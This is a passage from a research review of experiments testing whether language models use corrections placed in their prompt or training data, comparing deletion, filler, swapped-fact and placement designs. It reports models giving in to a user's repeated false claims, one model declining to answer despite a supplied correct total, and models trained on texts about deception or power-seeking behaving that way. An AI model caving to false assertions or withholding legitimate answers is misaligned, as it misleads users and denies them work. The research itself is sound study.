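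With an active control, one group might read a forecast of 4% and the other a forecast of 2%. The groups' beliefs then differ by λ(4 − 2), or one point, whatever people believed before. Both groups have just read about inflation, so greater attention to the topic cannot explain why their choices differ.

The designs also weight people differently. A passive comparison mostly reflects people whose initial expectations were far from the forecast and who were willing to revise them, while an active one mostly reflects people who respond strongly to any forecast. The two estimates can therefore differ in the same population even if neither is wrong. A government deciding whether to publish a forecast needs the passive comparison, because its alternative is to publish nothing. The active comparison is usually better for a researcher who wants to know whether expected inflation changes spending.

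Neither design shows whether a different presentation would have worked better. To find out, a researcher would have to give each forecast in the same two presentations and check in which one the difference between forecasts has the larger effect.

When information doesn't change behaviour, researchers have the same problem as a tester whose access contrast is zero. Haaland and colleagues cite one study in which information about unsafe arsenic levels led many households to switch wells, and another in which advice on avoiding worm infections had little effect. People may have disbelieved the advice, or believed it and still not acted. Most studies of this kind in developing countries measure only behaviour, and Haaland and colleagues argue that also measuring beliefs would help explain why only some information changes behaviour. Asking about belief would also have helped in the warehouse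 fire study, by identifying readers who remembered the correction but did not accept it.

### A strategy that brings no benefit

Developmental psychologists say that children have a *production deficiency* when they do not use a helpful strategy of their own accord, and a *utilisation deficiency* when they use the strategy but get little or no benefit from it. Daugherty and Ofen (2015) add that explicit instruction does not remove a utilisation deficiency.

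The psychologist Patricia Miller and others studied this with a task that lets the researcher see which strategy a child uses. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a version in which 12 small doors cover 12 drawings and the child has to memorise the locations of six of them. The efficient strategy is to open only the six relevant doors. Preschoolers tend to open all 12 and recall poorly. The summary predicts an intermediate stage in which children open only the relevant doors but their recall doesn't improve. Because the researcher records door choices and recall separately, they can tell whether a child with low recall didn't use the strategy or used it without benefit.

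One explanation, described by Frick et al. (2022), is that a new strategy takes so much effort that it leaves too few mental resources for remembering. Miller, Seier and colleagues (1994), in *What causes a memory strategy utilization deficiency?*, report evidence for two other causes. Some children did not relate the task to events they already knew about. Others chose the right objects to look at but did not connect this to naming them, the second strategy it was meant to support, so the choosing was of little use.

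The problem can return when the setting changes. In *Utilization deficiencies and transfer of strategies in preschoolers* (2013), children aged four and five kept using a selective strategy on two new tasks that had the same structure as the first but looked different, yet their recall declined. A tester who recorded only whether the children used the strategy would have concluded that it transferred successfully.

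### What carries over to language models

These designs transfer well to language models. Any test of a correction should include a memory check that doesn't influence the answers it is meant to explain. Johnson and Seifert put their questions about contradictions last for this reason. With a language model, the tester can use separate copies of the same context for the memory question and the task, which avoids the order effects that spoiled Tulving and Pearlstone's second test. The children's tasks suggest also recording an intermediate step, such as whether the model writes down the new price before it multiplies. Later tests of acknowledgement in models do something similar.

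Active controls are easier to run with models than with people, because a tester can invent both values. The replication by Connor Desai and Reimers is a reason to be careful with wording. A correction that repeats the old price of 12 may itself make that number appear in the answers, so the tester should also try a correction that gives only the new price.

The finding about alternative causes suggests comparing corrections that only deny a fact with corrections that also replace it. "The price is no longer 12" gives a model no other price to multiply by. Similarly, an agent looking for a fault may go back to blaming a full disk after reading that the disk is not full, if there is no other cause in the log. As with the rags, though, supplying the true cause would add new information.

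The psychological explanations apply much less well to language models. Johnson and Seifert told their readers not to turn back, so readers could not see the correction when they answered the questions. A model's prompt still contains both the old price and the correction while it answers. A transformer can draw on either at every step, so a failure to retrieve a memory, as in humans, is not the obvious explanation for its errors, although architectures that compress earlier text can lose part of it. A model might also keep using a discredited cause for reasons other than needing a coherent story, such as the cause appearing more often in the prompt. Results like those of the fire experiments would not distinguish these possibilities.

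Limited mental capacity is an equally uncertain guide to a language model's failures. A cap on response length can stop a model from finishing a long calculation, but the tester can raise the cap, which isn't possible with a child's capacity. The economists' model assumes that a single belief guides both what people say and what they choose. The language model in the price-list example could nearly always state the new price but often failed to compute with it, so no single value of λ describes both results.

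## Experiments that withhold or supply the fact

A tester can ask the same language model the same question with and without a fact, because the model starts each run with only its weights and its context. Making this comparison with people usually requires two groups, since a person who has read a fact cannot forget it on demand. The table shows four ways to make the comparison with a model, using the sentence "The price has been 14 per unit since March."

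| Design | What the tester does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the sentence | The model already knew the price |
| Filler | Replaces it with a sentence about opening hours | Any added sentence would have helped |
| Answer passage | Adds a supplier's letter that states the price | The search software did not find the price |
| Content swap | Changes 14 to 15 | The mention of a price change was enough |

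### Deleting the fact

An early example of deletion comes from automated fact-checking, in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Researchers found in 2019 that such models can reach the right verdict from the claim alone, so accuracy did not show that a model used the evidence.

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) used evidence that annotators had already matched to each claim, so search errors could not affect the results. Software then removed a sentence or an optional part of one, such as an adjective, a number or part of a date, leaving the rest grammatical. One claim in the data is that Arthur Jeffrey Dempster discovered uranium-235 in 2005, while the evidence gives the year as 1935. Without the year, the evidence no longer refutes the claim, so a model should answer that it has too little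 information.

If the verdict stays the same after a deletion, the model may have ignored the missing words, or the words may not have mattered. Atanasova and colleagues separated these cases by asking people whether the remaining text was still enough to check the claim. The three models they tested, all small by current standards, were worst at detecting missing adverbs (21% accuracy) and best at detecting missing parts of dates (63%). The models often reached a verdict without evidence that people considered necessary, but these figures don't show whether the models relied on the wording of the claim, facts learned in training or the rest of the evidence.

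Atanasova and colleagues also considered replacing words instead of deleting them, but decided against it because a new word can itself influence the prediction. If the verdict changed, it would be unclear whether removing the old word or adding the new one had caused the change.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied deletion to whole documents and much larger models. Domain experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, and made sure each context contained everything its tasks required. To prevent models from answering from memory, the experts invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material, or chose obscure and very recent sources. GPT-5.1, the best of the ten models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the contexts, it solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks.

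The access contrast is therefore about 23 points, and prior knowledge explains almost none of the model's successes. A perfect reasoner would also have scored close to zero without the contexts, because it could not apply a fictional country's laws without reading them.

The 76% of tasks that GPT-5.1 failed with the context present are harder to interpret, because a response had to meet every criterion for its task, and there were 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each of 16 criteria with an independent probability of 91% would solve only 22% of tasks, so a model can score low while using most of the material correctly. Dou and colleagues also classified the failures. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures, misused something in it in 61.5% and made format errors in 35.3%, with many responses in more than one category. Models that solved more tasks tended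 to ignore the context less often, but misuse occurred in at least 60% of failures for all ten models.

CL-bench has no clean condition for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the models' error comes from failing to use the information they were given. Some of the format errors, for instance, would probably occur even if the model had memorized the fictional laws.

### Replacing the fact with filler

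Deleting the fact also shortens the prompt. Replacing it with filler of the same length avoids this side effect. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), a study by a single independent researcher, includes such a control in a test of what models should carry over from one session to the next.

In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A planted remark says that the pens cost $27 in total, and the model arrives at $55. A new session then receives only a short note about this session. The user says that the pens subtotal is wrong and asks the model to recheck it, without giving the right figure. The tester either supplies or withholds the list of quantities and prices. The table gives the share of correct totals in 96 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 24 runs of Grok 4.3.

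| Content of the note | Llama 3.1 8B | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and prices | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong total | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong total and filler | 0% | 0% |

The note with filler was at least as long as the note with the quantities and prices, so length cannot explain the difference. Restoring the quantities and prices let both models redo the sum. Kwon found a similar pattern with eight models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles retail orders and is scored on the final state of a database. The agent took the right action in 76% of runs when the note described the product options the customer had requested. The rate was 6% when the note recorded only the mistaken exchange, 4% when it also had filler, and 3% when it was blank. These runs covered only 12 different cases.

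When the note kept the whole arithmetic problem, including the prices, adding filler raised Llama's success rate from 61% to 85%. Kwon suspects that this was an effect of position. The same kind of filler made no difference when the note lacked the needed information, so a tester should measure the effect of filler in both cases.

Two conditions that withhold the fact can also have the same success rate but produce different errors. With a blank note, Llama and Grok declined to answer every time. With the wrong total in the note, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of runs and Grok in 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both conditions when they could answer in ordinary prose. When the answer format required a number, they repeated the old wrong total in 72–100% of runs, but never produced that total from a blank note. This difference matters to a firm that would rather have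 no total than a wrong one.

In another test, the user supplied the correct total. When the note contained only the wrong total, Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the correct one in every run, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it in 7 of 32 runs and declined to answer in the rest. When the note contained the quantities and prices, all three models gave the correct total every time.

Opus's failures cannot be due to a missing answer or weak arithmetic, because the prompt stated the total. Kwon attributes them to the model withholding an answer it cannot recompute without the underlying figures. If the user has the authority to set the total, Opus failed to use a correction, but if the user might be mistaken, withholding the answer is defensible. Either way, adding the quantities and prices gives the model new evidence, so the comparison does not isolate its ability to use the total it was given.

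A related test suggests that wording matters too. When the user asserted a wrong value as established fact and the note contained no prices to check it against, Sonnet adopted the value in only 9% of runs. It had accepted the correct value every time when the user supplied it as an instruction. Sonnet had no way to work out which value was right, so the wording may explain much of the difference. However, the two tests differed in both value and wording, so they cannot separate the effects.

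### Supplying a passage that contains the answer

If a model is given a passage known to contain the answer and still answers wrongly, a failed search cannot be the cause. Pandey gave such passages to models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small compared with leading commercial models.

Pandey first asked each model 1,000 questions without a passage, and counted those it answered correctly as known to that model and the rest as unknown. The smallest model knew 1.3% of the answers and the largest 18.5%. He then searched a store of 500,000 Wikipedia passages and found one containing the answer string for 756 of the questions. He compared the models' answers when they were given no passage, passages from an ordinary search, or the passage containing the answer. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

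| Parameters | Unknown, ordinary search | Unknown, answer passage | Known, ordinary search | Known, answer passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 4.6 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| 3 billion | 6.2 | 12.8 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
| 7 billion | 8.0 | 14.6 | 48.8 | 58.4 |

Without a passage, the rates are 0% for unknown questions and 100% for known ones by definition. The 7-billion-parameter model failed far more questions than it knew, so the net effect of the answer passage was a gain of about 4 points:

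0.815 × 14.6 − 0.185 × 41.6 = 4.2

The ordinary search results are a rough substitute for filler. On known questions, they did more harm than the answer passages, but the difference was not statistically significant for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Pandey concludes that at these sizes the presence of any passage matters more than its quality. The comparison is less clear on unknown questions, because some of the search results also contained the answer.

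Using a single run to split questions into known and unknown is unreliable, because a model that is unsure of an answer may get it right in one run and wrong after a slight change to the prompt. Since the same run is also the baseline, some known answers would be lost and some unknown ones gained even if the passages had no effect. A tester can avoid this by running the no-passage condition twice with different wordings, using the first run to sort the questions and the second as the baseline.

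Pandey used automatic rules to classify the 2,588 failures that occurred when models were given a passage containing the answer. The largest category was output with no meaningful overlap with the passage, which accounted for 61% of failures in the largest model and all failures in the smallest. Refusals made up 24% in the largest model. About 7–8% of failures were formatting problems, such as a correct answer inside a longer sentence. In a manual review of 96 cases, the annotators agreed 89% of the time.

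A model may process a passage and still produce unrelated text, so the lack of overlap does not establish Pandey's interpretation that the models ignored the passage entirely. The refusals are also ambiguous. The 3-billion-parameter model replied that it could not tell from the context who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera*, although the passage contained the name Andrew Lloyd Webber. If the passage mentioned him without saying that he wrote the music, the refusal was correct.

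The four models in the table were compressed to four bits per weight. An uncompressed model with 8 billion parameters also lost accuracy with ordinary search results, but Pandey reports no result for it with answer passages. He also did not test the small models with just the sentence that contained the answer.

### Swapping the fact for another

When a passage states a true and well-known fact, a model's correct answer could come from the passage or from memory. Experimenters can tell which by changing the fact in the passage, as in the active control that economists use.

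In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models with three kinds of context. For the unfinished sentence "The White Stripes originated in", the *gold* context correctly said that the band came from Detroit, the *conflicting* context said Bristol, and the *irrelevant* context was an unrelated statement about a comic series. With gold or conflicting context, a model scored a point if its answer matched the context. With irrelevant context, it scored a point if its answer was the same as with no context. The table shows three sets of percentage scores on simple facts like this one.

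| Model and prompt | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, default prompt | 99.3 | 25.7 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4.1, selected prompt | 100.0 | 95.6 | 94.0 |
| Command A, default prompt | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-4.1 seldom followed the context when it contradicted what the model had learned, as the conflicting score shows. This rules out the possibility that the model followed the context regardless of its content, which the nearly perfect gold score in the first row could not rule out. The low conflicting score does not show that GPT-4.1 was unable to follow a false statement, because the default prompt gave no instructions, and a better prompt raised the score from 25.7% to 95.6% with the same kind of conflicting context.

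Command A, a model made for answering from retrieved documents, has a perfect score on conflicting contexts, but an unrelated statement changed its answer in about 96% of cases. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show that it can tell relevant text from irrelevant text, and a swap test without the irrelevant condition would have missed this problem. The scoring may exaggerate the problem because it compares only the first token, so a different opening word counts as a different answer.

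Prompting helped much less with real questions and Wikipedia passages. GPT-4.1 followed 54.2% of the conflicting passages with the default prompt, which already contained instructions and examples, and 49.2% with the selected prompt. Testing only on the short invented statements would have overstated how much prompting helps.

The Wikipedia passages also show that filler can give away the answer. For 244 of the supposedly irrelevant passages, about 14%, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. Hagström and colleagues suggest that some of these passages contained the needed information after all. Others were just page headings that named the answer, such as "Scythe" for a question about the grim reaper's weapon. Such filler raises the success rate in the control condition and makes the fact look less useful than it is.

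Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, examined whether the effect of a swapped fact depends on the task. They used questions with more than one documented answer and identified each model's own answer by asking in several ways. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with this answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible one. If a model's answer is that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible alternative is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

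Contradictory passages made little difference when the task was to copy the sentence containing the answer. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer a multiple-choice question using only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. Trouble finding the relevant sentence is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The gap doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 failed to use the passage, though, because it could have answered correctly from memory when the two agreed.

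Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. The swapped facts changed its answers despite this instruction. A tester who checked only whether answers followed the passage would have counted these errors as successful use of the information.

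## Experiments that keep the correction and change how it is presented

A use contrast needs two conditions that contain the same correction. Keeping the content fixed is harder than removing or swapping a fact, because moving a sentence changes the text around it, and rewording it can add a hint or an instruction. A large use contrast is therefore hard to interpret until the tester knows what else changed besides the presentation.

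### The text before the correction

A correction often reaches a model after it has answered. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested whether the earlier answer makes the correction less effective. Ni chose 100 four-option exam questions that Qwen3.5-27B answered inconsistently (right in three to five of seven screening runs) and recorded the model's reasoning and answer for each. When the recorded answer was wrong, a note named the right option, for example "Another participant says the answer is B."

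In the simplest condition, the model received only the question and the note. In the others, Ni put text from the first answer before the note. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each condition.

| Text before the note | No note | Bare note | Note with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 21.4 | 80.2 | 95.0 |
| Question and the model's reasoning and answer | 8.5 | 23.3 | 71.4 |
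| The same text, quoted as another participant's | 15.7 | 44.8 | 80.0 |
| Question and the model's answer only | 29.6 | 43.9 | 89.7 |

For the bare note, the use contrast between the first two rows is 80.2 − 23.3 = 56.9 points. Part of this gap exists without any note, because a second run of the plain question sometimes gives a different answer, and the model changes its answer less often when its earlier reasoning is in view. So R(0) differs between the two presentations and does not cancel, unlike in the price-list example. The access contrast is 58.8 points in the first row and 14.8 in the second, a difference of 44 points. Ni's own estimate, which uses only cases with readable answers in all four conditions, is 40.3 points, with a 95% interval from 15.3 to 63.9. For the note with an explanation, the same calculation gives 7.2 points, and the interval includes zero.

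The note was identical, but the prompts differed in two ways. The replayed reasoning puts an argument for the wrong option into the context, and a model that starts from the question alone may not produce that argument again. The replay conditions also end with a request to keep or change the answer, which the question-only condition lacks. Ni tested the effect of this request by replacing the reasoning with filler such as "Let me think about this carefully", and found no clear effect. That test used notes naming a wrong option, so the request may still have contributed to the drop in corrections.

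Replaying the model's reasoning also protects right answers. On unstable questions that the model had first answered correctly, a bare note naming a wrong option left it with a wrong answer in 27.6% of cases, compared with 1.9% when its own reasoning was replayed. When the note came with a persuasive false argument, the replay cut the rate from 40.2% to 20.5%. Quoting the reasoning as another participant's work protected the answer about equally well, so most of the effect does not depend on the model treating the text as its own. Whether this behaviour looks like a fault or like robustness depends on whether a tester measures only corrections or only bad advice.

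Whether the replay helps overall depends on how often the notes are right. If 100 wrong answers were followed by correct bare notes and 100 right answers by wrong ones, then at Ni's rates the model would end with about 153 right answers out of 200 without the replay and 121 with it. The replay would increase the number of right answers only if more than about two thirds of the notes were wrong. If every note came with an explanation, the replay would make little difference, with totals of 155 without it and 151 with it.

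Some of the "correct" notes may have been incorrect. Ni had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check the answer key, and it accepted the key for only 79 of the 100 unstable questions. On those 79, the replay's protection against bare wrong notes was weaker (14.6 points instead of 22.3) but still clear.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, edited the conversation after a model had given in to a false claim. They began with factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked in two different wordings. A scripted user then contradicted the model, asserted a wrong answer, insisted on it and appealed to an authority, stopping as soon as the model adopted the wrong answer. The researchers saved the conversation at that point and made several copies with different histories. Every copy ended with the same question and an instruction to disregard earlier claims.

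The experiment used 46 such conversations with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The model answered 16 of the 46 questions correctly with the full history and 42 when the history held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. It answered 41 correctly with no history and 32 with only its original correct exchange.

Lack of knowledge cannot explain the failures with the full history, because the model had already given the right answer twice. But the full history contained the false claims and the model's own correct first answer, while the neutral history contained neither. The experiment therefore shows that removing text can restore an answer, but it does not show that rearranging the same text can.

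The result is also narrow, since the difference between full and neutral histories was not significant for the Qwen and DeepSeek models after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Llama gave 7 right answers instead of 16 in an earlier run of the full-history condition with different execution settings.

Clearing the history does harm when the user is right. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that, whenever a model reversed its answer, asked it the question in two fresh conversations and kept the answer only if both agreed. Persistent false answers fell from 2 to 0 of 200. On a separate set in which the user's correction was true, right answers fell from 163 to 0 of 200, because the fresh conversations lacked the correction, as in a withheld condition.

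### Place, source and tone

In a second experiment, Ni varied the note itself, using 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening runs. Most of the notes named a wrong option, so the error rate measures how often the model followed bad advice. The model may respond differently to corrections. The error rate without a note was 0.9%. The table shows the error rate in percent for notes in three places. The system message in the first row is a block of instructions that precedes the user's message.

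| Place of the note | Bare note | Note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system message | 11 | 62 |
| Start of the user's message, before the question | 14 | 67 |
| After the answer options | 22 | 40 |

A bare claim did the most harm when placed just before the model's answer, while a claim with an argument did the most harm when placed before the question, so no single position is best for every statement. In the first two rows, the note is in different messages but in the same position relative to the question, and the error rates are close. Moving a note from the system message to the end of the user's message therefore mostly measures the effect of position, not the authority of the system message.

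The paragraph stayed the same in all three places, so the comparison isolates the effect of position, but how far the result generalises is less certain. Ni repeated the experiment with an independently written prompt that used only confidently worded notes. For such notes, moving a bare claim from the system message to the end raised the error rate by 18 points in the original prompt, but by only 2 points in the new one. Moving a note with an argument lowered the error rate by 21 points in the original prompt and 22 in the new one. The two runs also differed in hardware and permitted response length, but the position of a bare claim evidently matters much more in some prompts than in others.

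The new prompt also included correct notes with true explanations. On the unstable questions, the model's error rate was 14.8% without a note. With the correct note, every completed response was right, wherever the note was placed. The use contrast is therefore zero, but because the success rate could not go any higher, placement might still matter for notes without explanations or for harder questions.

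The note's source and tone had large effects in the original prompt. Attributing a wrong note to the session organiser or a named professor instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points for bare notes and 25 for notes with an argument. The organiser and the professor had nearly the same effect. Stating the answer outright, instead of calling it probable and admitting doubt, raised the error rate by 16 points for bare notes and 27 for notes with an argument. When the note was placed after the answer options, the error rate was 6.6% for a hedged bare note from a participant and 49.9% for an assertive bare note from the organiser.

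Here the content did not stay entirely the same, because a note's source and tone are also evidence. But the model reliably answered these questions on its own, so following any of the notes made its answer worse.

Dutta and colleagues either spread the same false claims over several turns of a conversation or put them all in the last turn, and gave the model the same number of chances to respond in both versions. Qwen 3.5 4B adopted the false answer 27.3 points more often when the claims were spread out. The difference was 9.5 points for a Llama model and −1.2 points for a DeepSeek model, and neither was significant. Because the claims were the same in both versions, the difference for Qwen is due to their arrangement.

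They also had two people write twelve different challenges to a correct answer. Depending on the wording, Qwen's rate of adopting the false answer ranged from 22.2 points lower to 8.3 points higher than with the standard challenge. On average, all three models adopted the false answer less often with the new wordings, so a tester who had used only the standard one would have overestimated how often they do so. Each model was tested on only 23 to 37 questions, so the figures for single wordings are imprecise.

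### The form of the statement

Software can state the same fact as an entry in a list, a label on an event or an ordinary sentence. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) compared such forms in scenes where a model speaks as a game character. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model's character does not understand Spanish but still mentions the mirror and the warehouse when a companion asks what the mechanics said.

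This study uses "access" differently, to mean what the character can hear, see or understand. The model always receives the whole scene. The statement that the character cannot follow the speech works like a correction, because it overrides the assumption that the character knows everything in the prompt. To apply it, the model must leave the hidden fact out of the reply.

Leaving out a fact is harder to score than stating one, because a vague or evasive reply also omits it. Zhang therefore included scenes in which the character could perceive the same event and a good reply would mention the fact. To account for lucky guesses, Zhang also paired each scene with another that hid a different object in a different place. The score, *net use*, is the share of replies that name the scene's hidden fact minus the share that name the paired scene's. It is zero when the model leaves the fact out and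 100 points when every reply reveals it.

One experiment stated the boundary in three forms to 11 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download):

- A list named everyone who perceived the event, and the character was not on it.
- A flag on the event stated directly that the character did not perceive it.
- The flag came with a prose rule about what the character could know.

Replacing the list with the flag lowered net use by 18 to 33 points for speech the character could not hear, speech in a foreign language and actions out of sight. It changed net use by only 3.4 points for private messages. Adding the prose rule lowered net use by a further 18 to 38 points for unheard speech, unseen actions and private messages, but by only 4 points for foreign speech.

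A perfect reasoner would learn the same thing from the list and the flag, so comparing them keeps the relevant information fixed. The list just requires an extra inference from the missing name. The prose rule may also tell the model how to behave, so its effect could come from the added instruction as well as the clearer statement.

Misunderstanding the boundary did not cause most of the leaks. In separate runs, Zhang asked the models whether the character could perceive the event. On a second set of 96 scenes, net use averaged 60.7 points both overall and among cases where the model had answered that question correctly.

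Prompt features unrelated to the boundary also mattered. Gemma-4-31B often revealed unheard speech in one of Zhang's experiments and almost never in another, although both marked the speech as inaudible. To find out why, Zhang moved features of the first prompt into the second, one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's net use from 0 to 62 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, changing only the character description raised it from 9 to 68. On a fresh set of scenes, the same changes raised net use from 0 to 96 for Gemma and from 6 to 72 for Qwen.

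Changing the layout alters almost nothing except the presentation. A new character description adds different text, but nothing in it should affect whether the character heard a remark.

Four of the six proprietary models still did well when Zhang changed the layout, the character description, the question and the system message together, staying at or below 1 point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 0.5 to 13 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21. All six had scored close to zero in the original format, so testing only that format would not have shown this difference.

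Removing the hidden fact from the prompt was the most effective change. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away," so the model no longer had to apply a statement about which facts to ignore. Average net use for the open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know.

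### Competing text

In the price-list example, the outdated price stays in the prompt next to the correction. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much such an outdated statement harms models' answers. They used numbered statements from a benchmark for agent memory and told the models that higher-numbered statements are newer and replace any older ones they contradict. Many of the newer statements are deliberately false in the real world. For example, an early statement gives Paris as the capital of France and a later one gives Harare, so the right answer is Harare.

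For each of 74 questions about facts that had changed, the researchers prepared two sets of four statements. One set had the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other set replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated statement. The table shows how many questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Newest statement and three unrelated | Newest, outdated and two unrelated |
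|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 of 74 | 33 of 74 (44.6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 74 of 74 | 65 of 74 (87.8%) |

In all 50 cases where a model answered correctly without the outdated statement but incorrectly with it, the model gave the outdated value. The newest statement, the instructions and the number of statements were the same in both conditions. The outdated statement adds content, but the numbering rule makes it irrelevant, so a perfect reasoner would answer every question correctly in both conditions. The first set is the clean condition because it contains nothing outdated, and the drops of 55.4 and 12.2 points from it are use shortfalls.

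The outdated values also tended to match what the models had learned in training. This prior knowledge did not cause errors by itself, since both models answered every question correctly when the outdated statement was absent, but it may have made them more likely to accept that statement when it was present. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order of old and new values, or using unfamiliar names, to separate the effect of prior knowledge from that of the outdated statement.

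The instructions also had a large effect. With an earlier prompt that encouraged Qwen2.5 to answer "UNKNOWN" when in doubt, the model answered 39 of the 74 questions correctly when the outdated statement was absent and 9 when it was present. The researchers developed the final prompt on the same questions, so a perfect score without the outdated statement may overstate how well the model would do on new questions.

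Supplying more statements made the problem worse. When search software supplied about 34 statements instead of 4, Qwen2.5's accuracy on all 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though every selection included the newest statement. On the 74 questions about changed facts, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. The outdated statement was also present in both the smaller and larger selections, so its addition cannot explain the drop.

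Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, kept the same two contradictory passages and changed only their order. A typical question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One passage gives the correct amount, and the other gives a wrong amount in otherwise identical words. They tested six open-weight models on questions that each model answered correctly both with no passage and with the correct passage alone.

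When the prompt contained only the false passage, the models gave the wrong amount in 75.4% of cases. When it contained both passages, they gave the wrong amount in 3.9% of cases if the correct passage came first and in 38.1% if the false one did. The use contrast is 34.2 points between two prompts that contained the same sentences.

The models did worse when the correct passage came second, so the order effect can't be explained by their treating the later passage as an update. Both passages followed the question, so the models may have favoured the first passage either because it came first or because it was closer to the question. Anthropic varied the distance of a reminder in its replays of recorded agent sessions.

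Poikarayil and colleagues also put the outdated statements before their replacements, the order in which a false passage did the most harm here. A tester could check whether order contributed by listing the newer statement first and keeping the numbers the same.

A true passage about the wrong year was much easier to overcome than a false one. A passage giving California's minimum wage for 2016 misled the models in 29.2% of cases by itself, but in at most 1.4% when the correct passage came before or after it. Wang and colleagues point out that, unlike the false passage, this one does not contradict the correct passage.

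They also told the models to use only applicable passages and to abstain if the passages conflicted. When the models were given both the correct and false passages, abstentions rose from 1.7% to 44.5%. But when they were given only the correct passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%, a drop that would not have shown up in a test that counted only wrong amounts.

Labelling a false claim as unverified can reduce its influence without deleting it. Dutta and colleagues took 167 conversations in which a model had adopted a false claim, and kept the claim in the history either as an assertion or as a quotation marked as unverified. The models gave the false answer in 70 cases with the assertion and 13 with the quotation. The label adds a warning, so the two versions differ in content as well as presentation, but the result shows that a warning separate from the claim can work when both are in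 the prompt.

### Warnings in training documents

Unlike a correction in a prompt, a warning in a training document is not available for the model to read when it answers a question. Training adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the documents better, and the warning can affect the answer only through those adjustments. Similarly, readers of the warehouse fire reports had to rely on memory because they could not turn back to reread them.

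cdr.cz's *AI si zapamatovala nesmysl lépe než upozornění, že jde o lež*, a Czech news report from 2026, describes experiments on what researchers call "negation neglect", the tendency of a model to absorb a claim from training documents but not the statement that it is false. The researchers invented six absurd claims, for example that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. They then generated thousands of realistic articles, comments and forum posts about the claims and trained models on them. The table shows how often a Qwen model accepted the claims.

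| Training documents | Acceptance of the false claims |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 2.5% |
| Claims without warnings | 92.4% |
| Claims with separate warnings that they are false | 88.6% |
| Claims with a correction that names the true winner or fact | 39.9% |
| Denial inside the sentence | Fell sharply (no figure reported) |

The separate warnings appeared at the start of a document or next to particular sentences, and lowered acceptance by only 3.8 points. Repeating them did not solve the problem, nor did labelling the documents as fiction or as coming from an unreliable source. The model also drew conclusions from the false claim, such as predicting that Sheeran would easily beat other runners in a 100-metre race.

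Naming the real winner, Noah Lyles, worked better than a warning alone. But the name adds new information, as the gasoline-soaked rags did in the warehouse fire study.

Comparing separate warnings with denials inside the sentence comes closer to testing whether the model uses information it was given. Both formats tell a reader that Sheeran did not win, but they give the model different sentences to learn from. A document with a separate warning still contains the statement that he won, and training rewards the model for predicting those words. The sentence "Ed Sheeran did not win" never states the false claim on its own. The better result with denials inside the sentence may therefore come from removing the false statement rather than from a clearer denial.

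According to cdr.cz, models trained on texts about deception, power-seeking or harmful advice also behaved in similarly problematic ways whether the texts recommended the behaviour or warned against it.

These figures do not show whether the model failed to store the warnings or stored them but did not apply them when it answered. A recitation check, in which the tester asks the trained model whether the documents called the claim false, could help distinguish the two. Moving the warning is harder than in a prompt because the developer would have to rewrite the documents and retrain the model. The tester could instead put the true fact in the prompt and test whether the model uses it.

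## Tests of whether the correction was read but not acted on

Like the readers of the warehouse fire reports, the model in the price-list example could repeat a correction but often did not apply it. A recitation check cannot show where the failure occurred, so testers examine several stages separately. The table uses an order for ten units, which costs 120 at the old price and 140 at the new one.

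| Stage | Test | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the correction | Ask for the fact directly | The model answers 14 |
| Acknowledging it | Look for the correction in an ordinary response | The response mentions the new price |
| Drawing the consequence | Ask what follows from the correction | The model rejects a total of 120 |
| Acting on it | Check the result | The total is 140 |

A model does not have to go through these stages in order. It can give a total of 140 without mentioning the price change, and it can get a small order right without using the new price, because the minimum charge applies.

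### Stating the correction

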